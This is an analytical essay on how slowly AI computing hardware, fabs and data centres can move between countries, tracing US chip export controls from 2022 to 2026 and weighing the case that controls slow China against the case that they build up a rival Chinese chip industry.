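# How slowly AI computing capacity can move between countries, and what that means for governing it

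## The parts of AI computing capacity, how long they take to build and how long they last

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI models, together with the hardware that supplies it, which is mostly specialised processors. Analysts usually measure it in H100-equivalents. One unit is the capacity of a single H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026), a yearly survey of the field, reports that the world total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to 17.1 million H100-equivalents. A few countries hold nearly all of it. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study of data-centre economics from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in 2025 and 14 percent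 were in China.

That concentration makes hardware attractive to people who want to govern AI. Compute governance means steering AI development by monitoring, allocating or restricting computing power. Its best-known instrument is the export control, a law requiring a licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad or to listed users. Governments also use subsidies to attract chip factories and data centres, and some set compute thresholds in law, which are amounts of training computation above which a legal duty applies to a model or its developer. Many of these policies are based on the assumption that the hardware stays roughly where it is, and that anyone cut off from it needs years to rebuild it elsewhere. That assumption is safer for a high-voltage grid connection than for a rack of processors, which fits on a cargo plane.

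### The layers, from tools to power

The supply chain for AI computing starts with chipmaking tools, the machines that deposit material on silicon wafers, etch it away and print circuit patterns. For the finest patterns, chipmakers depend on extreme-ultraviolet printing machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Chipmaking tools are large and delicate, but they can be sold and shipped abroad. American sales of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, then fell to $4.2 billion in 2024, according to trade data in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and administers export controls, cited the risk of such purchases when companies asked for longer notice of new rules. It replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given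 buyers in China time to acquire key tools (BIS, 2023).

Chipmaking tools can also outlast the generation of chips they first made. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes almost every leading AI chip, is converting tools from its 5-nanometre lines to make more of its newer 3-nanometre chips, according to *TSMC Q1 Earnings*, techsoda's newsletter account of the company's results in early 2026.

A fab is a factory that makes chips. In remarks reproduced by SemiWiki, an industry site, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up. That makes three to five years from breaking ground to full output. Focus Taiwan, a Taiwanese news service, puts the cost of TSMC's first three fabs in Arizona at $65 billion, or about $22 billion each. Companies do not move fabs, but they can remove the tools and install them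 in another fab once it has been built.

A processor from a fab needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging to become a leading AI chip. HBM is stacked memory, and three companies produce it: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. In advanced packaging, TSMC mounts the processor and memory side by side on a thin silicon wiring layer.

Shortages of packaging and then memory have held up production. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, shows this in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), using quarterly estimates of the components that the four leading US chip designers consume. Packaging was the bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025, and the shortage eased during 2025 as TSMC expanded. Memory then ran short, and Epoch expects that shortage to last through 2027. The packaging shortage therefore took about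 a year to ease, and the memory shortage may take close to three. Demand kept growing while suppliers added capacity, so these periods are not strictly build times.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the most expensive component of an AI chip and made up about two-thirds of component spending by the end of 2025. It is also easy to move between countries. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, the month the United States restricted such sales.

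Finished chips go into servers, which are mounted in racks. Servers cost about the same all over the world, and operators replace them every three to six years. They usually arrive at the end of a data centre's construction, when the hall is ready.

The hall is a shell full of cooling and electrical equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) tracks large American sites through satellite images and permits. These sites take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of capacity, enough to power around a million American homes, though some of those dates are projections. Phillips-Robins and colleagues instead measure time to power, the time from a project's approval to its first running chips. They estimate that a much smaller site of 100 megawatts would take from 22 months in the United Arab Emirates to 42 in Germany.

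Those months are often spent waiting for power. In the United States, a new source of electricity took an average of five years to connect to the grid in 2023, compared with less than two years from 2000 to 2007. Large transformers, which raise and lower voltage between long-distance lines and users, now take more than two years to arrive in North America, and sometimes five. Large gas turbines take two to three years or more. Developers in a hurry generate their own electricity on site, usually from gas, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate the wait for that equipment at one to two years. They report that most operators treat on-site generation as a temporary supply until they can connect to the grid.

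The table compares the layers. Its cost shares are fractions of different totals, because the upstream plants add to a data centre's costs only through the price of its chips.

| Layer | Time to build or obtain | Service life | Can it move? | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking tools | Part of the fab's schedule | Longer than one chip generation | Yes, as freight, but only into another fab | Inside the cost of the fab |
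| Fabs | 2–3 years, then 1–2 to ramp up (SemiWiki) | Several chip generations | No | About $22 billion each in Arizona |
| Memory and packaging plants | About 1 year (packaging) to nearly 3 (memory) for shortages to ease | Similar to fabs | Plants no, memory stacks yes | HBM: about two-thirds of an AI chip's component cost (Epoch AI) |
| Finished chips and servers | Depends on the plants above | 3–6 years | Yes | 68–80 percent of a data centre's capital cost |
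| Data-centre buildings | 1–3.6 years to one gigawatt (Epoch AI) | Well over a decade | No | 20–32 percent, with cooling and on-site electrical equipment |
| Power supply | 1–2 years for on-site gas; about 5 for a new US grid source | Decades | Mostly no; mobile gas generators are an exception | On-site equipment in the row above; electricity usually under 10 percent of yearly revenue |

### The mismatch inside a data centre

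The two figures for the share of spending that goes on chips and servers come from different counts. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite Bank of America research that puts IT equipment at about 80 percent of capital spending in current data centres. Epoch AI puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion, or 68 percent, is IT hardware. On either count, most of the money goes into equipment that a forklift can carry and that the owner will replace within a few years. The hall and its power connection account for a fifth to a third of the cost, but they determine when the equipment can start running.

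The cheaper part therefore has an outsized effect on returns. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt American data centre worth roughly $10 billion over its life cycle. A one-year delay reduced that value by about $550 million, and doubling the price of electricity reduced it by $441 million. They acknowledge that the model rests on many contestable assumptions about future chip prices and demand, and they trust the ranking of the factors more than any single figure. The ranking makes sense, because a site of this size with current chips brings in nearly $200 million a month once it is full, and waiting for a transformer delays all of that income.

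In economics, fixed capital is long-lived productive equipment and structures, such as fabs, data-centre buildings and power plants. Turnover is the rate at which new capital replaces old. A data centre's chips turn over faster than its building. The Carnegie model follows a site for twelve years, assigns it a further value after that, and assumes new chips every four years, so one building houses three sets in the twelve years. Analysts disagree about how long chips stay worth running. At each replacement, the owner can put the new chips elsewhere, but having a hall with power already connected is a strong reason to use the same site.

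Stock is the capacity installed at a given date, and flow is the capacity added over a period. In most heavy industry, a year's flow is a small fraction of the stock, but in AI compute it is currently most of the stock. If the stock grew 3.3-fold in a year to 17.1 million H100-equivalents, it was about 5.2 million a year earlier, and about 70 percent of the capacity was less than a year old. This estimate is rough because 3.3 is an average over several years and the calculation ignores retired chips. At this rate, a rule that applies only to new shipments would cover most of the world's capacity within about a year, and data on who owns that capacity would quickly become outdated.

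An investment is sunk, or irreversible, when the investor cannot recover the money by selling the asset or using it for something else. Suppose a company has built a hall and a power connection for 100 megawatts of servers, which at Epoch AI's rates costs about $1.4 billion without the servers. The hall is only half full, demand is weak and no one wants to buy it. Another country now offers cheaper electricity. The company could move its servers there, but it cannot recover the $1.4 billion whether it leaves or stays, so that sum does not affect the decision. It compares the cost of running the existing hall with the full cost of a new one and the time it would take to build. Electricity generally costs an American AI data centre less than a tenth of its revenue, so even a half-full hall should easily cover its power bill. The company therefore stays and puts its next servers in the empty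 half.

Powered sites are scarce in 2026, so the same company might well find a buyer, in which case its investment would not really be sunk. But the hall would stay in the country under its new owner. For a government that wants to tax or inspect data centres, that probably matters more than whether a particular firm can recover its money.

### Four meanings of "moving compute"

People use the phrase "moving compute" for at least four different things, and the speeds involved run from seconds to years.

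A company can ship chips that it has already installed, and shipping costs little relative to the value of the servers. But the owner of that 100-megawatt site forgoes up to $200 million for every month that its chips are in transit or waiting for power, and the chips lose value as newer ones appear. The owner also needs a data hall with power at the destination.

Sending new chips elsewhere is easier than moving installed ones, because it doesn't interrupt anything already running. Since chips arrive last and cost about the same everywhere, a buyer can in principle decide late where to send them, provided another site has power ready. Export controls on chips mainly affect these new shipments. For example, the US rule of January 2026 on sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what customers receive for use in the United States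 (Federal Register, 2026).

Building new plants in other countries is the slow way to move capacity, and fabs take longer and cost more to build than data centres. TSMC expects volume production at its second Arizona fab in the second half of 2027 and at its second Japanese fab in 2028, as techsoda reports. These fabs don't take capacity away from Taiwan, where TSMC is also adding a fab, but a country's share of the total can fall even while its own capacity grows.

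Remote access means using chips in one country from another, usually by renting them through a cloud provider. Only data crosses the border. A user can start within minutes of signing a contract, and the owner or the host government can end the arrangement about as fast. While access lasts, it may be as good as owning the chips for a firm that wants to train a model, but it doesn't change a government's count of the hardware within its borders.

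US rules dealt mostly with physical shipments until November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set a general limit on remote use. The limit uses total processing performance (TPP), the US export-control measure of a chip's power: trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The threshold is 12 million TPP, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Above it, an exporter needs a licence for chips that it knows will go into a data centre serving companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or roughly 15,800 TPP, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, while the largest data centres hold hundreds of thousands of chips.

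### US export controls from October 2022 to November 2026

Most of the dates up to September 2025 come from the Congressional Research Service. The Entity List names foreign organisations to which exporters may not send controlled goods without a licence.

- 7 October 2022: BIS restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of tools for making such chips.
- January 2023: BIS extended the rules to Macau.
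- October 2023: BIS tightened the chip limits, with effect from 17 November, to catch the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to pass the old ones.
- April 2024: BIS updated the chip rules again, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* notes.
- October 2024: BIS opened its programme of pre-approved buyers to data centres worldwide.
- December 2024: BIS restricted HBM and more chipmaking tools, and added 140 Chinese and China-linked organisations to the Entity List.
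- 13 January 2025: the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with three tiers of countries.
- March 2025: BIS added 42 Chinese organisations to the Entity List.
- April 2025: BIS required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China.
- 13 May 2025: BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- May to July 2025: BIS imposed, then lifted, a licence requirement on chip-design software for China.
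- August 2025: BIS approved sales to China of the H20 and AMD's MI308, with 15 percent of the proceeds going to the US government.
- 2 September 2025: BIS withdrew standing permissions for Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China, with effect from 31 December.
- 30 September 2025: BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones.
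- 10 November 2025: the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year.
- December 2025: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25 percent payment.
- 15 January 2026: BIS began case-by-case review of H200-class sales to China, a day after a 25 percent tariff on such chips, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) recounts.
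- 31 May 2026: BIS confirmed that exports to Chinese-headquartered companies need a licence wherever the recipient is located, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.
- 9 November 2026: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged that suspension to 10 January 2027.
- 19 November 2026: the remote-access rule took effect, added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, as Morrison Foerster reports.

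## The view that immobile hardware makes AI governable

Anyone who holds a trained AI model, its training data or a published algorithm can copy it and send it abroad almost at once, but nobody can copy a data centre that way. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) built the first full case for compute governance on this difference. Its nineteen authors disagree about which policies, if any, a government should adopt, but they all argue that hardware gives governments a practical way to see, steer and restrict AI development.

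Sastry and colleagues give two reasons for acting on hardware instead of waiting for finished models. The computation used to train notable models doubled roughly every six months between 2010 and 2023, so a developer without many chips cannot keep up. And once a model exists, a single copy runs on so little hardware that no regulator could find every copy. They point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers the ingredients of weapons as well as the weapons themselves.

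### Four properties of compute

Their case rests on four properties of hardware that data, algorithms and skilled people mostly lack. Some depend on hardware being slow to move, and others on it being slow to copy, meaning that a second producer or owner would need a long time to build an equivalent.

**Detectability.** Large AI systems take up land and draw a lot of power. A cluster of 20,000 H100s needs more than 25 megawatts before counting networking, storage and cooling. Its owner needs planning permits and an allocation of electricity. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide were in the 100-megawatt class in 2023. Inspectors and satellites can mainly detect the fixed capital, meaning the hall, the cooling plant and the power connection. These stay in place, are visible for months before the first chip arrives, and are much easier to spot than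 a crate of processors.

**Excludability.** Whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it, if necessary by unplugging it, and two users cannot use the same computing power at the same time. Information is harder to restrict, and the US government failed when it tried to limit access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Excludability depends on chips being slow to copy, since a user who loses access cannot quickly make a duplicate. It has little to do with chips staying in place, because if a chip is flown to another country, its new holder can exclude people just as easily.

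Computing hardware is **quantifiable**. Officials can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth, but they can't measure a research team's talent in the same way. Chips can be measured even if they move, but a register of who owns which chips relies on them staying in place. At recent growth rates, the register would also be badly out of date within a year.

A few companies dominate the supply chain for AI chips. In 2020 TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for chips at 10 nanometres and below, and Samsung had the rest. ASML's monopoly in extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines rested on decades of development and billions of dollars. Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. Sastry and colleagues call this supply inelastic because newcomers face high barriers and existing producers cannot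 raise output quickly. The concentration would be of little use to a regulator if rivals could copy these companies quickly, for example by building their own ASML in a year.

### The argument in steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the case looks like this:

1. Training the most capable AI models, and running them for many users, takes very large numbers of specialised chips.
2. A few companies make those chips and the tools behind them.
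3. Anyone cut off from these companies needs years to replace them.
4. The chips work in large, visible sites that take a year or more to build and cannot move.
5. A government with authority over the suppliers or the sites therefore has time to learn of a project and act, before the people behind it can find equivalent hardware elsewhere.

The conclusion depends on whether regulators can act faster than a rival can obtain computing capacity, so a long rebuilding time is not enough by itself. BIS took a year, from October 2022 to October 2023, to close the gap in its rules that let Nvidia sell the A800 and H800 to China. A regulator can tolerate a year's delay if a rival needs five years to build a substitute industry, but not if the rival can rent equivalent chips abroad the same afternoon.

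The premises also support two different policies. Few suppliers and slow replacement are enough to justify denying hardware to a rival country, even if data centres were easy to move. Regulating developers at home depends much more on data centres staying where they are.

### Denying a rival chips and tools

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, wrote *China's AI Chip Deficit* in response to the H200 decision of December 2025. He supports denying China AI chips, arguing that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity generation, which leaves computing power as the one American advantage.

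The controls he defends work together. Chip controls prevent Chinese companies from buying the best processors or having TSMC make them, so China has to produce its own. Tool controls then limit the chips that Chinese fabs can make. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, remains at the 7-nanometre generation, which Nvidia last used for the A100 in 2020. McGuire expects the best American AI chip to be seventeen times as powerful as Huawei's best by late 2027, up from about five times in late 2025. Tool controls matter to this argument because tools are the part of a fab that can be moved between countries. If China could import them freely, it could replace its lost suppliers sooner, and the chip controls would achieve less.

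McGuire's objection to the H200 sales follows from the same reasoning. He estimates that three million of these chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply in any year before 2028 or 2029. If he is right, slow replacement protects the American lead only while the American government refuses to license the sales.

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, an essay by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, defends the controls on narrower ground. It projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI processors at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 to 4.8 million, including 790,000 A800s and H800s. But Harithas doubts that national totals decide whether China can keep pace, because it only has to gather enough chips for one laboratory to do so. He thinks China can already match the clusters of about 100,000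 chips behind the leading American training runs, and might keep up as those clusters grow to 300,000 or 500,000.

On this view, the benefits of the controls come later. If a single training run needs millions of chips by 2030, China's smuggled processors, weakened export models and domestic output will no longer be enough. The controls are meant to make entry more expensive, which they can do despite some leakage. The argument is therefore more robust to smuggling than a case for a complete embargo would be, but it depends on a forecast. If training runs stop growing, or developers learn to do the same work with fewer chips, China may never run short.

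### Regulating developers who cannot quickly leave

The immobility of hardware is used to answer a standard objection to strict AI regulation in one country, which is that developers will move to a laxer one. A small software firm can relocate with its staff and laptops, but a frontier AI developer can't move quickly because it also needs a data center with a power supply and tens of thousands of chips. Sastry and colleagues say that a large site can cost up to several billion dollars, that its permitting and power allocation are complex, and that even companies with multibillion-dollar budgets wait months or years for large chip orders. A developer that moves has to go through these delays again while its competitors keep working.

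Suppose a government introduces inspections that cost the owner of a 100-megawatt data centre $50 million a year. The owner could avoid them by shipping the servers to a country without inspections. By the Carnegie estimates given earlier, a full site of this size brings in nearly $200 million a month, so idling the servers for only two months would cost about $400 million. That equals the cost of eight years of inspections, and the servers last only three to six years. The move could be that quick only if an empty hall with power were ready at the destination. Without one, the owner would wait 22 months even in the United Arab Emirates, the fastest country in that study. The owner would almost certainly stay and accept the inspections.

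A developer can, however, build its next data centre abroad without interrupting its current operations. If a developer's capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, the recent world average, and it put every new chip in another country, the regulating country's share of that capacity would fall from 100 percent to about 30 percent after one year and 9 percent after two. Few developers could find powered sites fast enough to do this. Still, a regulator's control over existing sites can lose much of its value within a few years if new investment goes elsewhere. Whether regulation actually diverts investment is an empirical question that can't be settled by pointing to sunk costs.

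Many developers also don't own their sites. Sastry and colleagues note that renting chips from a cloud provider is more common than owning them. A developer that rents can leave when its contract ends, but the provider still has the building, so rules that bind the provider are harder to escape than rules that bind only the developer. Sastry and colleagues discuss, among other measures, requiring both cloud providers and developers to report how much computation goes into training. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, also told owners of very large clusters to report the clusters' locations.

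### What proponents concede

Large sites may not be visible enough for the argument to hold. Sastry and colleagues accept that an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial facility, although they knew of no AI supercomputer hidden underground. The CSIS essay suggests that China could disguise the power use of large clusters at aluminium smelters or near hydroelectric dams. It warns that the United States might discover major Chinese advances only one or two years after they happen. If regulators discovered data centres equally late, the sites would already be running and the long construction time would not have helped.

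A regulator that finds a data centre still doesn't know what runs inside it. To find out, it would need the owner to monitor customers' work and distinguish AI from other computing, which raises privacy problems. Sastry and colleagues say that training would also be harder to detect if it became practical to spread it over many data centres, and the CSIS essay refers to reports that Chinese developers already do this.

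Other concessions concern how much hardware dangerous AI requires. Better algorithms and chips let a developer reach a given level of capability with fewer processors. Some specialised models also need little computation, and Sastry and colleagues say that military applications call for other kinds of governance. These are probably the most serious limits, since they weaken the first premise, and if a small data centre is enough, it doesn't matter how slowly a large one moves. In response, Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments regulate only industrial-scale computing and periodically review which technologies they control.

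A concentrated supply chain makes enforcement possible but doesn't guarantee it. McGuire reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million AI chip dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of a processor, for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, even though TSMC is one of the most concentrated points in the supply chain and is in a friendly jurisdiction. He also acknowledges that estimates of Chinese production are uncertain, and that American rules at the time let Chinese companies use the cloud to rent chips they could not own.

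### The AI Diffusion Rule

The fullest attempt to govern AI by location came in the last days of the Biden administration, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule introduced a licence requirement for sending advanced AI chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, to any buyer in any country. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without repeating that work. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025), published the day the rule was released, ranked it among the administration's most ambitious acts of economic and technological policy.

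The rule then sorted countries into three tiers. Companies from eighteen allies, including Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they met certain conditions. The existing near-ban stayed in place for Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Every other country faced limits on quantity, which are converted to H100s in the table at 15,800 TPP each.

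| Who the limit applied to | Limit | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer using the exception for small orders | 26.9 million TPP a year | 1,700 H100s |
| One middle-tier country, under ordinary licences | 790 million TPP in total for 2025–2027 | 50,000 H100s |
| One company with approval to build in a middle-tier country | 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000 H100s, rising to 320,000 |
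| One company from the United States or an ally with worldwide approval | 25 percent of its computing power outside the top tier, and 7 percent in any one country there | Depends on the company |

American companies with worldwide approval also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. For companies with approval in a single middle-tier country, BIS set the limits about twelve months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need, so these companies could build large data centres but not ones at the frontier.

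BIS said it had chosen to focus on the "physical locations of model weights and large clusters", and it left people abroad free to use American models through apps and programming interfaces. But it put some limits on remote access, requiring buyers in allied countries to certify that they would not rent companies from outside the top tier enough computing power to train a controlled model.

The percentage limits are hard to reconcile with the idea that hardware stays where it is. Existing data centres would have stayed in the United States without a rule, but BIS was worried about where companies would put their next chips. It used law to preserve a distribution that it expected the market to change. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* reads the country caps as an admission that officials could not police every buyer. With fewer surplus chips worldwide, fewer could reach China.

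The AI developer Anthropic supported the framework, saying in a submission that American dominance in AI depended on a continued compute advantage. In its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, described control of hardware as the most promising way to steer the spread of AI. Nvidia was the most prominent corporate opponent, according to Kharon, a risk-research firm. Morrison Foerster also records protests from American partners and allies. Some critics expected the rule to speed up China's drive for self-reliance, Lawfare noted that January.

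The middle-tier countries had an obvious grievance, since each was capped at 50,000 H100s for three years, about 0.3 percent of the 17.1 million since installed worldwide. Approved companies could add far more because their chips did not count towards the cap, but they had to accept American security conditions. When the Trump administration dropped the rule, BIS said it would have stifled American innovation and downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status".

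That announcement came on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. The rule stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, and companies could not be sure which parts still applied. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded it and confirmed that the government had never enforced it. Because this most ambitious attempt to govern AI by location was never enforced, nobody knows whether the caps would have kept large clusters in the United States and allied countries, or whether buyers would have found ways round them.

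According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept two parts of the earlier rule: an exception for companies that manufacture or develop the chips, and the worldwide reach of the provision that extends US licensing to advanced chips made abroad with American technology. The new rule gives less weight to location alone. A Malaysian company now needs a licence to receive advanced AI chips in Malaysia, while an American company with a data centre there is exempt from that requirement if the exporter reports the shipment.

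## The view that controls buy time and build up a rival industry

Supporters of a chip ban count on China needing years to replace the chips it can't buy. Critics think a ban shortens that time. A Chinese company that can buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to struggle with worse domestic ones, but once it loses access, it becomes a guaranteed customer for whatever Chinese factories can make. On this view, controls delay China but also help build a Chinese chip industry that might otherwise have stayed small.

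Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of this argument. In Taipei in May 2025, he called the export controls "a failure" and said they had spurred Chinese companies on and brought them more government support. Nvidia had about 90 percent of China's AI chip market before the controls and, by Huang's account that month, 50 percent after them. Blablová and Rahman (2025) cite both figures in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, an Epoch AI analysis, but disagree with Huang about how close China is to catching up. The lost share is limited evidence for the argument, since a ban on Nvidia's best chips would reduce its sales anyway. The argument holds only if Chinese producers also filled the gap with chips they would not otherwise have made.

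In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the United States is best served "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". His company profits if that argument prevails, but he doesn't ask for unlimited sales. He also said that Americans should get the most advanced chips first and more of them than anyone else.

Some officials in the second Trump administration have made a similar case. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim of selling China weaker chips was to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", as quoted in JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. President Trump instead spoke of jobs and taxpayers, an argument that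 would hold even if the sales did nothing to slow Chinese chipmakers.

Sources that don't sell chips give this view more qualified support. A 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report by Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva studied US export controls on Chinese customers in general and found that they reduced the market value of the affected American suppliers by about $130 billion. This supports the complaint about lost revenue, but it doesn't show that Chinese rivals grew as a result. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* defends the controls but accepts that they can "at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts, not stop them".

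### How a ban creates customers

A new chipmaker has trouble winning its first large customers. Nvidia has refined its programming software, CUDA, for more than fifteen years, while developers often describe Huawei's equivalent, CANN, as unstable and poorly documented. Engineers who can get Nvidia chips usually avoid Huawei's, so Huawei gets few bug reports, little revenue and little practice at making the chips.

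A ban breaks that circle by forcing Chinese AI companies to make domestic chips work. Blablová and Rahman report that Huawei has sent teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help them adapt their code. Once a company has adapted its code, switching back to Nvidia takes more work.

Controls can also build up rivals further up the supply chain. In February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping that recent breakthroughs had eased worries about US controls. Ren described a network of more than 2,000 companies working towards over 70 percent self-sufficiency across the whole chip supply chain by 2028, according to CSIS. Ren had reasons to sound confident in front of the president, and the 70 percent figure is a target rather than a result. But many of those companies would probably have fewer customers if Chinese fabs could freely buy American tools.

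Chinese developers may also have learned to get more out of each chip because chips were scarce. The H800, Nvidia's export version of the H100, exchanged data with other chips more slowly than the original. CSIS cites the analyst Ben Thompson's observation that many of the techniques used by DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI laboratory, suit chips with this limitation. This gain is harder for China to keep to itself than a factory would be, because DeepSeek published its methods and American companies have adopted them.

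### Why a plant can outlast the ban

Economists use the word hysteresis for an effect that persists after its cause has gone. In trade it arises when entering a market takes a large sunk investment.

In an invented example, a plant that can make 100,000 chips a year costs $2 billion and lasts five years. Ignoring interest, it has to earn back $400 million a year, or $4,000 a chip. Materials, wages and electricity cost another $6,000 a chip, so no company will build the plant unless it expects an average price above $10,000. But once the plant exists, the owner will run it at any price above $6,000, because it can't get the $2 billion back. At prices between $6,000 and $10,000, existing plants would therefore stay open but no company would build a new one.

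Now suppose that an equivalent imported chip sells for $8,000, and that a ban on imports pushes the local price up to $14,000.

| Period | Price of a chip | Earned per chip above running costs | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | $8,000 | $2,000 | Doesn't build, since it needs $4,000 |
| During the ban | $14,000 | $8,000 | Builds |
| After the ban | $8,000 | $2,000 | Keeps the plant running |

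The first and last rows have the same price, but only the last has a Chinese plant. Foreign sellers would have to charge less than $6,000 to force the plant to close, although $8,000 was once low enough to deter anyone from building it.

Whether the company builds the plant depends on how long it expects the ban to last. One year at $14,000 followed by four at $8,000 would bring in $1.6 billion above running costs, which wouldn't cover the cost of the plant. Two years at the high price would bring the total to $2.2 billion, which would. So a ban that everyone expects to end within a year won't build up a rival industry, but one that looks permanent can, even if the government soon drops it.

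Avinash Dixit, in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989), showed that uncertainty pushes the two thresholds further apart. A company waits for a price above $10,000 before it builds, in case the price falls back, and stays open at prices somewhat below $6,000, because if it closed and the price recovered, it would have to pay the entry cost again. In the same year, Richard Baldwin and Paul Krugman applied the idea to exchange rates in *Persistent Trade Effects of Large Exchange Rate Shocks*, using the strong dollar of the early 1980s, which drew foreign companies into the American market. Because these companies had already paid to enter, they could find it worth staying when the dollar fell. An export ban resembles a very large swing in the exchange rate, because it removes the foreign competitor from the market altogether.

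Sunk costs keep the rival in business only until its plant wears out. In the example that takes five years, and the owner won't replace the plant if chips still sell for $8,000. The industry will last only if production also became cheaper during the ban. If practice brought the full cost down from $10,000 to $7,500, the owner would rebuild even with imports on sale. Higher yield, the share of chips that work, is one way to lower costs. Blablová and Rahman put SMIC's yield at 7 nanometres below 50 percent, against 90 percent for TSMC. Going from 50 to 90 percent would cut the manufacturing cost of each working chip by about 44 percent, if SMIC could do it with its existing machines.

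### Whether China lacks customers or machines

This assumes Chinese producers respond to a higher price by making more chips. Blablová and Rahman think the main limits are chipmaking tools, memory, low yields and weak software. A fab that can't buy machines will earn more when the price rises, but it won't produce much more. They also trace the state's push for domestic chips to a 2017 AI plan that named hardware as a national weakness, after which the government spent heavily on the industry. If so, Chinese chipmakers had strong state backing five years before the controls of October 2022.

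The Chinese chip designer Biren does not fit the critics' argument well. Its BR100 processor, announced in 2022, was briefly the fastest AI chip in the world by its published specifications. Export rules stopped TSMC from making the chip, so Biren never sold it in quantity. The controls held back a rival that was already close to the frontier, but Biren depended on a Taiwanese fab, so it was never part of the self-sufficient industry that critics worry about.

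Huawei's chips haven't gained on Nvidia's either. By the speeds that Blablová and Rahman list, Nvidia's best chip was about 1.2 times as fast as Huawei's in 2020, when US rules cut Huawei off from TSMC, 2.6 times as fast in 2022 and 3 times as fast in 2024. Blablová and Rahman describe the gap between Chinese and Western chips as closing because they measure from 2018, when it was about tenfold. But four years is a short time to rebuild an industry, and chip speed doesn't measure how many chips Huawei can make.

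About timing, the critics can reasonably reply that part of Huawei's effort was a reaction to controls from before 2022, since the United States put the company on the Entity List in 2019. Subsidies paid for plants but couldn't make Chinese developers want Chinese chips. Developers used Western hardware to train more than 90 percent of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024. AI companies tried the Chinese chips only when a shortage of Nvidia chips forced them to.

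The point about tools only partly rebuts the argument, since a ban on tools creates customers for Chinese toolmakers just as a ban on chips creates customers for Huawei. It still suggests a combined policy of selling China chips, so that Chinese producers lose customers, while continuing to withhold the tools those producers would need to expand. American policy came close to this in January 2026.

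### The H200 rule and what came of it

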